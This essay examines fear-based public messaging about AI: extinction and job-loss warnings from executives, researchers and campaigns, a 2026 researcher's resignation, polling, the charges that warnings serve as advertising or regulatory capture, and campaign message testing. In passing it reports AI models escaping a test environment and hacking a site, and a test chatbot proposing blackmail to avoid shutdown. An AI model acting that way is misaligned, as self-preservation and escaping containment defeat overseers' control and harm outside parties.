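# Fear-based messaging about AI: why critics call it manipulative, and what balanced alternatives look like

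## What fear-based messages about AI say and who sends them

A fear-based message about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public message that leads with a threat from the technology and is meant to change what people believe or do by alarming them. Most are warnings that AI will kill everyone or that it will take people's jobs. Critics on the left, on the right and inside the industry call many of these messages manipulative. Defenders answer that the dangers are real and that people should hear about them plainly.

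### Four terms

Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue so that one interpretation comes to mind more easily. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement groups AI with threats that can kill millions of people, without arguing that it belongs there. Readers who accept that grouping will probably think of treaties before product standards.

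In research on persuasion, a fear appeal is a message that describes a threat and usually recommends a response to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about AI for about two decades, published a clear example in August 2025. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that if researchers build superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people at everything) with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It then recommends "a sufficiently aggressive policy response". The one-sentence statement of 2023 also describes a threat, but recommends little beyond treating it as a "priority".

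Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The phrase in brackets irritated Benthall (2026), who asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* what could possibly be similarly bad. The usual answer is a permanent loss of control, in which people survive but never again decide anything that matters.

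Displacement is the loss of jobs or tasks because AI does the work instead. The best-known prediction of it came in 2025 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that Amodei has since described a labour market that adapts and creates new openings, but the college's researchers asked the British public about his 2025 prediction, and most people agreed with it.

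### The senders and what they want

Executives such as Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman want governments to act while their own companies keep building AI. Axios described the companies as moving at full speed "even as they practically beg for regulation or a global pause". The executives also want customers and investors, which is why so many people distrust their warnings.

Employees who resign publicly tend to address former colleagues as much as the public, and want those colleagues to object or slow down. Campaign groups such as MIRI and the Center for AI Safety want laws and treaties. They sometimes warn about people rather than machines. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the Center's director, Hendrycks (2026), warned that utilitarians at AI companies (people who judge acts by the total well-being they produce) might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

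Politicians who send these messages want support for a bill. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until the country has mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, has used the industry's own warnings as evidence, arguing that Congress should stop the people building AI because they admit the danger themselves.

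News organisations want readers, and some also want lawmakers to take notice. The editors at Axios called the Anthropic researchers' warnings "self-evidently scary stuff" and, in the same sentence, "impossible to validate or appraise", but published them, arguing that members of Congress needed to know. Headlines can add alarm. Landymore (2026) covered a Politico poll under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but the article's summary says that most Americans accept that the technology could destroy humanity, which a person can do without being terrified.

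Advertisers use a smaller threat, that of falling behind rivals who already use AI, to sell courses and software. Their ads are in a sense the most complete fear appeals, because they pair the threat with a remedy that people can buy immediately.

### From the pause letter to the employees' letter

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No pause followed. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of existing systems, replied that those harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and that regulators should address transparency and exploited labour.

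The Center for AI Safety's statement came two months later. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, more than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely. Hendrycks called it a "coming out" for people who had voiced such worries only in private. Unlike the March letter, which had asked for a particular act over a particular period, the May statement asked for nothing that anyone could later check, which probably made it easier for executives to sign. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, dismissed it as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it drew regulators' attention away from present harms. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it a bluff, then told Popular Science that most of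 the signatories meant well.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title includes no odds, but other prominent people who warn about AI do give them, and their estimates vary a good deal. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and also as saying, in April 2024, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%".

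By July 2026, many warnings about AI were coming from inside the companies building it. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that they signed it after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed testing environment. The letter was in the news for a while, but what followed in September was much bigger.

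### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there, and previously at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people who build AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives tone this down for the press but admit their fear in private. He added that this was not a marketing stunt.

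Coxon's allegation was narrower than many readers thought. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. In Coxon's account, researchers see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but feared that the race would lead it to cut corners later. His warning was a forecast from someone well placed to make one, although the word "whistleblower" in the headline suggests a disclosure of wrongdoing.

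*'Gambling with our lives'*, an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), puts the first post at 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts by 13 September. A view is one display on a screen, so the number of people must be smaller than the number of views. Even so, earlier resignations drew far less attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" reached about a million.

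Commentators disagree about why this message drew so much attention. paddo credits the replies, in which senior people agreed with it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, points to the summer's incidents, above all the news that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Lichtenberg points to the backlash against data centres, which had become majority opinion in the US that spring, and adds that a belief can also spread just because people keep encountering it. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes. The data-centre backlash probably doesn't explain the attention on its own, since Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got a fraction of the attention.

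The replies were unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. That figure is a personal judgement, with no record of past cases behind it. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo observes, they agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had floated a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei had published an essay the day before saying that pacing did not mean halting. The replies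 show that people close to the work believe the danger is real, but they don't settle whether that belief is right.

Politicians responded within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill he had already been drafting to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Lichtenberg reports that in Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development.

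The criticism came just as fast, and much of it concerned vagueness. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no documents, named no project that anyone could shut down and suggested no legislation, and so was "more likely to create anxiety than change". She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted "terrible policy" as the result. On the evidence Forlini is right. On the remedy she is a little unfair, because a temporary ban is a proposal, if a hedged one. Benthall put the same objection more formally. One standard way to think about risk multiplies three quantities,

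R = H × E × V,

where H is the probability of a hazard, E the value of what is exposed to it and V the vulnerability of the exposed thing to that hazard. Extinction warnings fill in E with everybody. For H they offer "AI", a word too loose, in Benthall's view, to carry a claim of that size.

Others attacked the sender or the belief. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon had reached so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job"; Coxon told Axios that he had spent four months at Anthropic. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) called apocalyptic proclamations a "tried-and-true way to build market hype". *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) called the claim preposterous and said its author had breathed the industry's fumes for too long.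 In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026) looked for the source of the headlines in the tech world's ideologies. The argument continued into late November, when the psychologist Pinker (2026) set out to separate AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

"Alarmism" and "advertising" are different charges, and they do not fit together very well. Hamiel portrays Coxon as sincere but deluded, while a marketing ploy has to be deliberate. A sincere warning can still be useful to a company that its author has left.

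### What polls find

The share of Americans worried about human extinction from AI ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters across polls, and much of that spread probably comes from the wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% said that human extinction because of AI was likely.

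Both results can be right. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred may be very concerned, because everyone's life is at stake, but would still not call the outcome likely. A question about "risk" falls between concern and likelihood. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Jain's survey also measured salience, or how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. Only 6% of the voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

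The best baseline for measuring change over time is a survey of 20,810 US adults by the polling firm YouGov (2023) on 3 April 2023, in which 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If the warnings of those years affected concern, they did not affect everyone equally. People may also not hold these views firmly. Android Central reported on an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo under a headline about most Americans expecting AI to destroy humanity one day, but 61% of respondents in the same survey thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

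In the King's College London survey, which Opinium ran in April 2026, 57% of the British public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, while 38% of workers worried about their own jobs.

When surveys let people compare risks, more of them worry about present harms and misuse than about extinction. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, not just AI. It found that 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. A Quinnipiac University poll asked specifically about AI and had people choose between two concerns; 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the most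 widely seen AI warning yet.

Most people who worry about AI do not want its development to end. Respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from 18 September, preferred to slow it down, and in the Quinnipiac poll 86% supported independent safety standards even if that meant slower development.

Critics say that fear-based messages about AI serve the people who send them, by making a product look powerful or a campaign look urgent. They also say the messages distort public understanding of AI, so that people picture a vague apocalypse and overlook harms that are already here. Finally, they say the messages exploit anxiety. In the days after Coxon's post, for example, Tenbarge's inbox filled with messages from frightened readers, few of whom could have done anything about superintelligence.

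## The case that companies and campaigns use fear for their own ends

Most companies play down the dangers of what they sell, but executives and researchers at AI companies have said in public that their product could kill everyone. Critics who find this odd mostly explain the warning as a form of advertising. They make a related complaint about campaign groups, which have no product to sell but need attention, donors and new laws. The critics say these groups test messages on the public and then send whichever one alarms people most.

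### How a warning can work as an advertisement

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics accept the seller's exaggerated claims about what a technology can do and object only to the consequences. In *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode with Vinsel, the presenters applied the word to AI and remarked that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

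The idea has a precedent in social media. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt recalled a point made by the journalist Joseph Bernstein about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that some people credited with swinging Brexit and the 2016 US election. Bernstein had noticed that alarm about the consultancy supported Facebook's own sales pitch. Advertisers would like a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt thought alarm about AI likewise helped OpenAI appeal to future employees and investors. Unlike the alarm about Facebook, which came from outsiders, alarm about AI often comes from the companies that make it.

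Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, gives the fullest version of the argument. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI companies spend enormous sums on a business model that is still speculative.
2. Investors will pay for that only if the technology is among the most powerful in history.
3. Nothing could be more powerful than a technology that can cause extinction.
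4. So a warning of extinction also helps to justify the investment.

He applies the same argument to customers, who have to let AI into their work and private lives before the bets pay off. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes.

The argument's weak step is inferring usefulness from destructive power. A virus can kill millions of people without being useful. The inference works only if the same general abilities, such as planning and acting without supervision, would make AI both dangerous and useful. AI companies do believe that, which is probably why the argument sounds more natural for AI than for a virus.

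It is also unclear how well the pitch works. Serazio points out that the pause letter of March 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so the warnings didn't drive investors away. But AI products also got much better in those years, and investors might have invested for that reason without the warnings. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, but a few days of losses don't show whether the pitch works either. A proper test would compare companies that warn with equally capable companies that don't, and none of these writers attempts one.

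Noahpinion's *AI has the worst sales pitch* takes the opposite view. It expresses amazement that the big labs tell the world their product might kill the whole species, and recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI once put the chance at about 2%, then amended this to "big enough to take seriously". Both views can be right because companies have more than one audience. An investor can treat a small chance of catastrophe as a sign of large returns, but it doesn't appeal to someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI fits this, since it found themes of empowerment and efficiency. When companies advertise to people at home, they offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. The argument that fear is a sales pitch is therefore more convincing about investors and recruits than about ordinary customers.

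Warnings can also bring prestige. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists covering Jacob Coxon's resignation hardly asked where such claims come from, because they assumed that the technology's makers must know best. Ball argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us cannot understand, and now seems to believe it. Under that myth, the more dangerous the technology seems, the more brilliant its makers appear. Ball's complaint about deference is fair, but it applies equally to insiders who say AI is safe.

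### Sincere people can still be selling

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that the risks can be real and that companies can still profit from a stock market listing, which OpenAI and Anthropic were both then planning. He calls the message both alarmist and advertising, and says it helps the sale, "intentional or not".

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the left-wing writer Richard Seymour also says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon up, believe what they say. Seymour argues that people building something with a 10% chance of killing everyone use that risk to justify their work, because they think worse people will build it first if conscientious people don't. He notes that similar fears helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.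 On this account, a researcher's fear can be sincere and still be a reason to give that researcher's employer more money.

The claim that companies benefit from the warnings as a side effect is more plausible than the claim that the warnings are a stunt, but it is also weaker. If it is right, critics can say that somebody profits from the fear, but not that the people who send the warnings are using it.

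Seymour also argues that the hype gets in through the way researchers describe language models. They find it convenient to describe a model as if it had goals, since this predicts its behaviour fairly well. In his view, the doom scenario then tacitly treats those goals as real causes inside the machine, which can generate new goals such as self-preservation. He thinks a model has no more internal goals than a thermostat has. The comparison is odd for his purposes, because a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees without wanting anything. Safety depends on which outcomes a system reliably brings about, and Seymour would need to show that models can't reliably bring about bad ones.

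Even a complete account of someone's motives would leave the danger an open question. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if there is danger) / P(warning if there is none)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts with a 5% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that companies would issue warnings with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.8 if it weren't, because warnings are profitable either way. A warning should then raise the reader's estimate only slightly, to about 5.6%. Showing that warnings are profitable therefore gives the reader no reason to think AI is safe, but it does give them a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't profit.

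### Rules that large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when established firms shape their industry's rules to protect themselves from competitors. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and writes about AI, has accused AI companies of attempting it for several years. He wrote his letter in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* while California was debating a safety bill called SB-1047. In it, he says that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy regulatory burdens on competitors, including developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

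Fear-driven regulation can help large companies, mostly because they can more easily absorb the cost of complying. Suppose a law requires tests, audits and reports that cost $20 million a year. That is a thousandth of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but all of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 million. Open-weight developers might be unable to comply with some rules at any price. If a law required a way to turn a model off in an emergency, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but nobody can switch off copies that strangers have already downloaded. A frightened legislature could therefore pass a rule that sounds modest but removes a large company's free competitors.

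Ng lists other ways people benefit from raising alarm. Entrepreneurs can use it to interest investors, and it is an easy way to get people talking. It lets a company say that its rivals' products are dangerous and its own are safe, lets a legislator pose as a rescuer, and creates business for firms that help others comply with new laws. He also describes how someone might become alarmist without planning to. They make a mild statement about danger, receive attention and praise, say something stronger, and then feel bound to stay consistent with it. This seems more realistic than a conspiracy, and it would apply equally to people who are praised for mocking doomers.

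One problem for the capture argument is that politicians who respond to extinction warnings don't always propose rules that incumbents like. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the labs increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm, much as they would if Boeing's head of safety said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would hurt the leading companies most. They may have thought a ban would never pass, but a company that issued warnings only to get a favourable licensing scheme was taking a considerable risk.

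The companies are also not on the same side. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump attack AI safety advocates as "doomers" whose regulations would favour Anthropic. This could mean that Anthropic is attempting regulatory capture and its rivals have noticed. But the attacks are hard to reconcile with a single industry strategy, since OpenAI's chief executive has issued some of the best-known warnings himself.

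Ng acknowledges that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that he himself strongly favours open source. He writes that arguments on the merits should count for most. The merits of a claim of regulatory capture depend mainly on the text of the proposed rule. For example, a licence that every developer must buy burdens small developers, while a rule that applies only above a very high level of computing power spares them.

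### The distraction claim

Critics on the left tend to worry less about competition than about what fear of AI distracts people from. Natasha Lennard, who writes for *The Intercept*, argues that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction gives the industry "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm that AI already does. She finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk joined the call for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She adds that the people who profit from AI are probably the same people who would profit from investment in AI safety.

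In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with earlier industries. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril says that AI companies use a new tactic, one that not even the nuclear industry tried. They draw attention to a possible future catastrophe so that documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small.

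Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. A 2021 European Commission document discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker law for other reasons, such as worry about European companies falling behind. Kayser-Bril thinks it unlikely that the executives agreed on a strategy in a secret meeting. He writes that they probably saw that the story was powerful and pushed ahead with it.

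In one version of the claim, the hype does direct damage as well as diverting attention. Branko Marcetic argues in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and that people unfamiliar with the technology are more likely to accept its output when it is wrong. Ordinary advertising is surely a bigger source of that overstatement than extinction warnings are, but a hospital manager who has heard that AI might outwit humanity could well assume that it can read a scan.

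The claim that extinction warnings distract the public from present harms looks doubtful. In YouGov's March 2026 poll, after three years of such warnings, twice as many Americans still worried about misinformation as about extinction. An experiment that SciTechDaily describes also found that people who read apocalyptic warnings stayed just as alert to present harms. But Kayser-Bril's argument is about legislators, who have limited time and can spend it on the wrong bill, so a survey of the public can't refute it.

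Writers on the left disagree about this, and some see fear of catastrophe as a reason to scrutinise the companies more closely. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), treats extreme labour-market disruption and security threats as existential risks, and concludes that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, tells readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

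Brian Merchant helped to popularise the marketing argument in 2023. He wrote, as quoted by Techdirt, that OpenAI had no reason to worry about frightening its customers, since it was selling "fearsome power". In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) still says that AI will not exterminate anyone, but he now thinks the idea that it could may help fuel the movement against big tech. If he is right, the warnings now have effects beyond any marketing purpose they had. His new position also raises the awkward question of whether activists on his side should welcome help from a message they believe to be false.

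### What campaigners learn from testing messages

Political parties and charities constantly use message testing, which means trying out several wordings on samples of the public to find which one moves them most. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from March, Ng (2026) objects to organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them.

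Ng cites as evidence a large study by an unnamed "UK group", crediting the newsletter AI Panic. The study is almost certainly *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, since Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory entry for the newsletter, lists an issue about it from that spring. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request, describes what looks like the same project. The researchers planned to show messages on subjects such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and extinction to different parts of a representative sample, and see who would sign a petition or join a campaign. According to Ng, the message about extinction largely failed, those about warfare and the environment resonated better, and those about jobs and children moved people to act.

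*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar American test in more detail. The team surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. Two of its four members work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans concerned about AI safety, and another works at the agency Blue State. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered fifteen questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

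In its simplest form, the score from a test like this is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Messages about jobs came first, followed closely by messages about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Those about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

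The method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important, but it also makes every score relative. Each question adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores must balance out around zero, and some theme has to come last even if all eighteen messages are stirring. The survey also recorded what people found compelling, but not whether they then did anything. The researchers' own focus groups suggest that one may not lead to the other, because people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job to political action. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

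Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor performance of messages about extinction partly to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death. They admit they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and their results fit it badly, because weapons of mass destruction and the stories about children that they recommend are also reminders of death. A simpler explanation is that people have seen bombs and children but never a superintelligence. The test is also more than a year old and predates the incidents and resignations of 2026.

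The paper's most contentious advice concerns the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They conclude that vivid stories of present harm are useful for raising AI's salience, "regardless of how common they may be".

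Critics could hardly ask for a clearer admission. The advice identifies an error that audiences are likely to make and recommends messages that benefit from it. There is something to say in its defence. The deaths were real, and a rare harm can deserve a law. A campaigner can tell a true story and add how often such things happen. But the paper doesn't suggest adding that, and a message that included it would probably score lower. (Whether using the error amounts to manipulation is a question for later.)

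The advice seems to work. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with one identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones because they were more vivid, even though they gave less information about how widespread the harm was.

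Trippenbach and colleagues still want to address extinction risk. They plan to engage people on jobs and children, then use that pressure to win general measures, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, that would also cover catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that this may not happen and that a campaign could get no further than parental controls for chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety advocates, also urges them to lead with concrete harms, because extinction mobilises people least.

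These results complicate the critics' case. If campaigners chose whatever worked best in tests, they would have dropped extinction by now, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would not have called a book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Groups that keep leading with a message that tests badly seem to believe it. The charge of opportunism fits better where a group worries mainly about extinction but talks to the public mainly about children. Ng sensibly suggests checking whether a group's position stays consistent or shifts to whatever concern is likely to sway the public at the moment.

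His own letter also appeals to fear. In it, he compares campaigns against AI to oil companies' efforts to spread fear of nuclear power, and he blames that fear for millions of premature deaths from air pollution. In response to the campaigns, he recommends a federal law to override state rules that limit AI development.

### Two changes to one script

The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel while listening to a script, so researchers can see which sentences improved or worsened their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that starts with current problems, moves through emerging ones to possible catastrophes, and ends with specific rules.

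Engagious rewrote the script between the two rounds. In July the script said that AI is making people dumber. This did poorly, because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. In August the script said instead that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better, slightly more so with liberals. Researchers could test whether AI makes people dumber, and the respondents had some evidence against it from their own lives, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious changed the script because of how people reacted, and nothing in its summary suggests that anyone had learned anything new about AI's effect on the mind.

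The other change prompted by the testing was better, because it replaced an appeal to authority with evidence, which audiences are right to want before they get frightened. In the July script, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the famous names with a plain account of a real incident from that summer, in which an AI system had behaved in a way its makers did not intend. Most of the respondents hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. What they had dismissed as conjecture in July now seemed possible to them.

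The size of either effect is uncertain because focus groups are small and the August script differed in other ways too. For example, it admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. In the first round, respondents supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds more widely, campaigners don't need the frightening part of the script to win support for those rules, though they may need it to make people care enough to call a senator.

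### Testing for clarity and testing for alarm

Campaigners were testing messages about extinction well before 2026. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys from 2023, each with fifty American or Dutch participants. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about it, and estimated again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The surveys had no comparison group, and people who answer the same question twice in a few minutes can guess what answer the researchers hope for.

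The study's definition of success matters more than its design. The researchers counted an item as effective if it raised a participant's estimate, whatever the starting point. A move from 10% to 20% counted as a success, and so would a move from 60% to 90%, even though 90% is higher than most experts would go. A commenter on the summary objected to counting people with "a new nightmare to stress them out". The organisation replied that some distress was unavoidable, that people can handle their emotions, and that they have a right to know. It compared AI to climate change, saying nobody regrets hearing about that in the nineties.

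The reply is a good defence of telling people about the risks, but not of judging messages by how much they alarm people. A researcher who tests for clarity asks whether people can afterwards say what the sender claims, how likely the sender thinks it is, and what they could do about it. A message that leaves a reader more frightened than the sender has failed that test, even though it would count as a great success if the researcher were measuring alarm. The surveys and focus groups can otherwise be identical, so it makes little sense to condemn message testing itself.

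Another group, the Campaign for AI Safety, ran tests in the same period. It found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats, according to Ben's Bites, which was summarising Weiss-Blatt's critical account. The two phrases mean different things, so a group that used each one with the party that prefers it would be changing its claims as well as its wording.

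### Paying for reach

Once campaigns have found a message through testing, they need people to see it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that AI safety groups were paying online creators to reach audiences the groups could not reach themselves. All the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One of its paid collaborations got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show *SciShow* got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, had funded thirty projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The eight-week Frame Fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

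Some of this work is plain education, and some of the videos avoid the direst forecasts, but others are less restrained. ControlAI's collaborations have included a video titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". He told them about one of his videos, which covered a test by Anthropic where a chatbot had raised the idea of blackmailing someone so that it wouldn't be switched off. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. He had found the murder detail deep in Anthropic's paper. But the researchers presumably had a reason for putting blackmail first, and Spartz changed the order because of the audience figures.

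A sponsored message can also differ from what its presenter believes. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it's silly to expect AI to kill us. He said he wants viewers to hear a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with people who criticise AI hype.

The complaints about campaigns and companies are connected because some of the same people have funded both. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were also early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI labs. But he did see "a real risk" that many advocates are too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. If he is right, the companies' influence makes the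 movement's demands milder, which is nearly the opposite of the usual charge.

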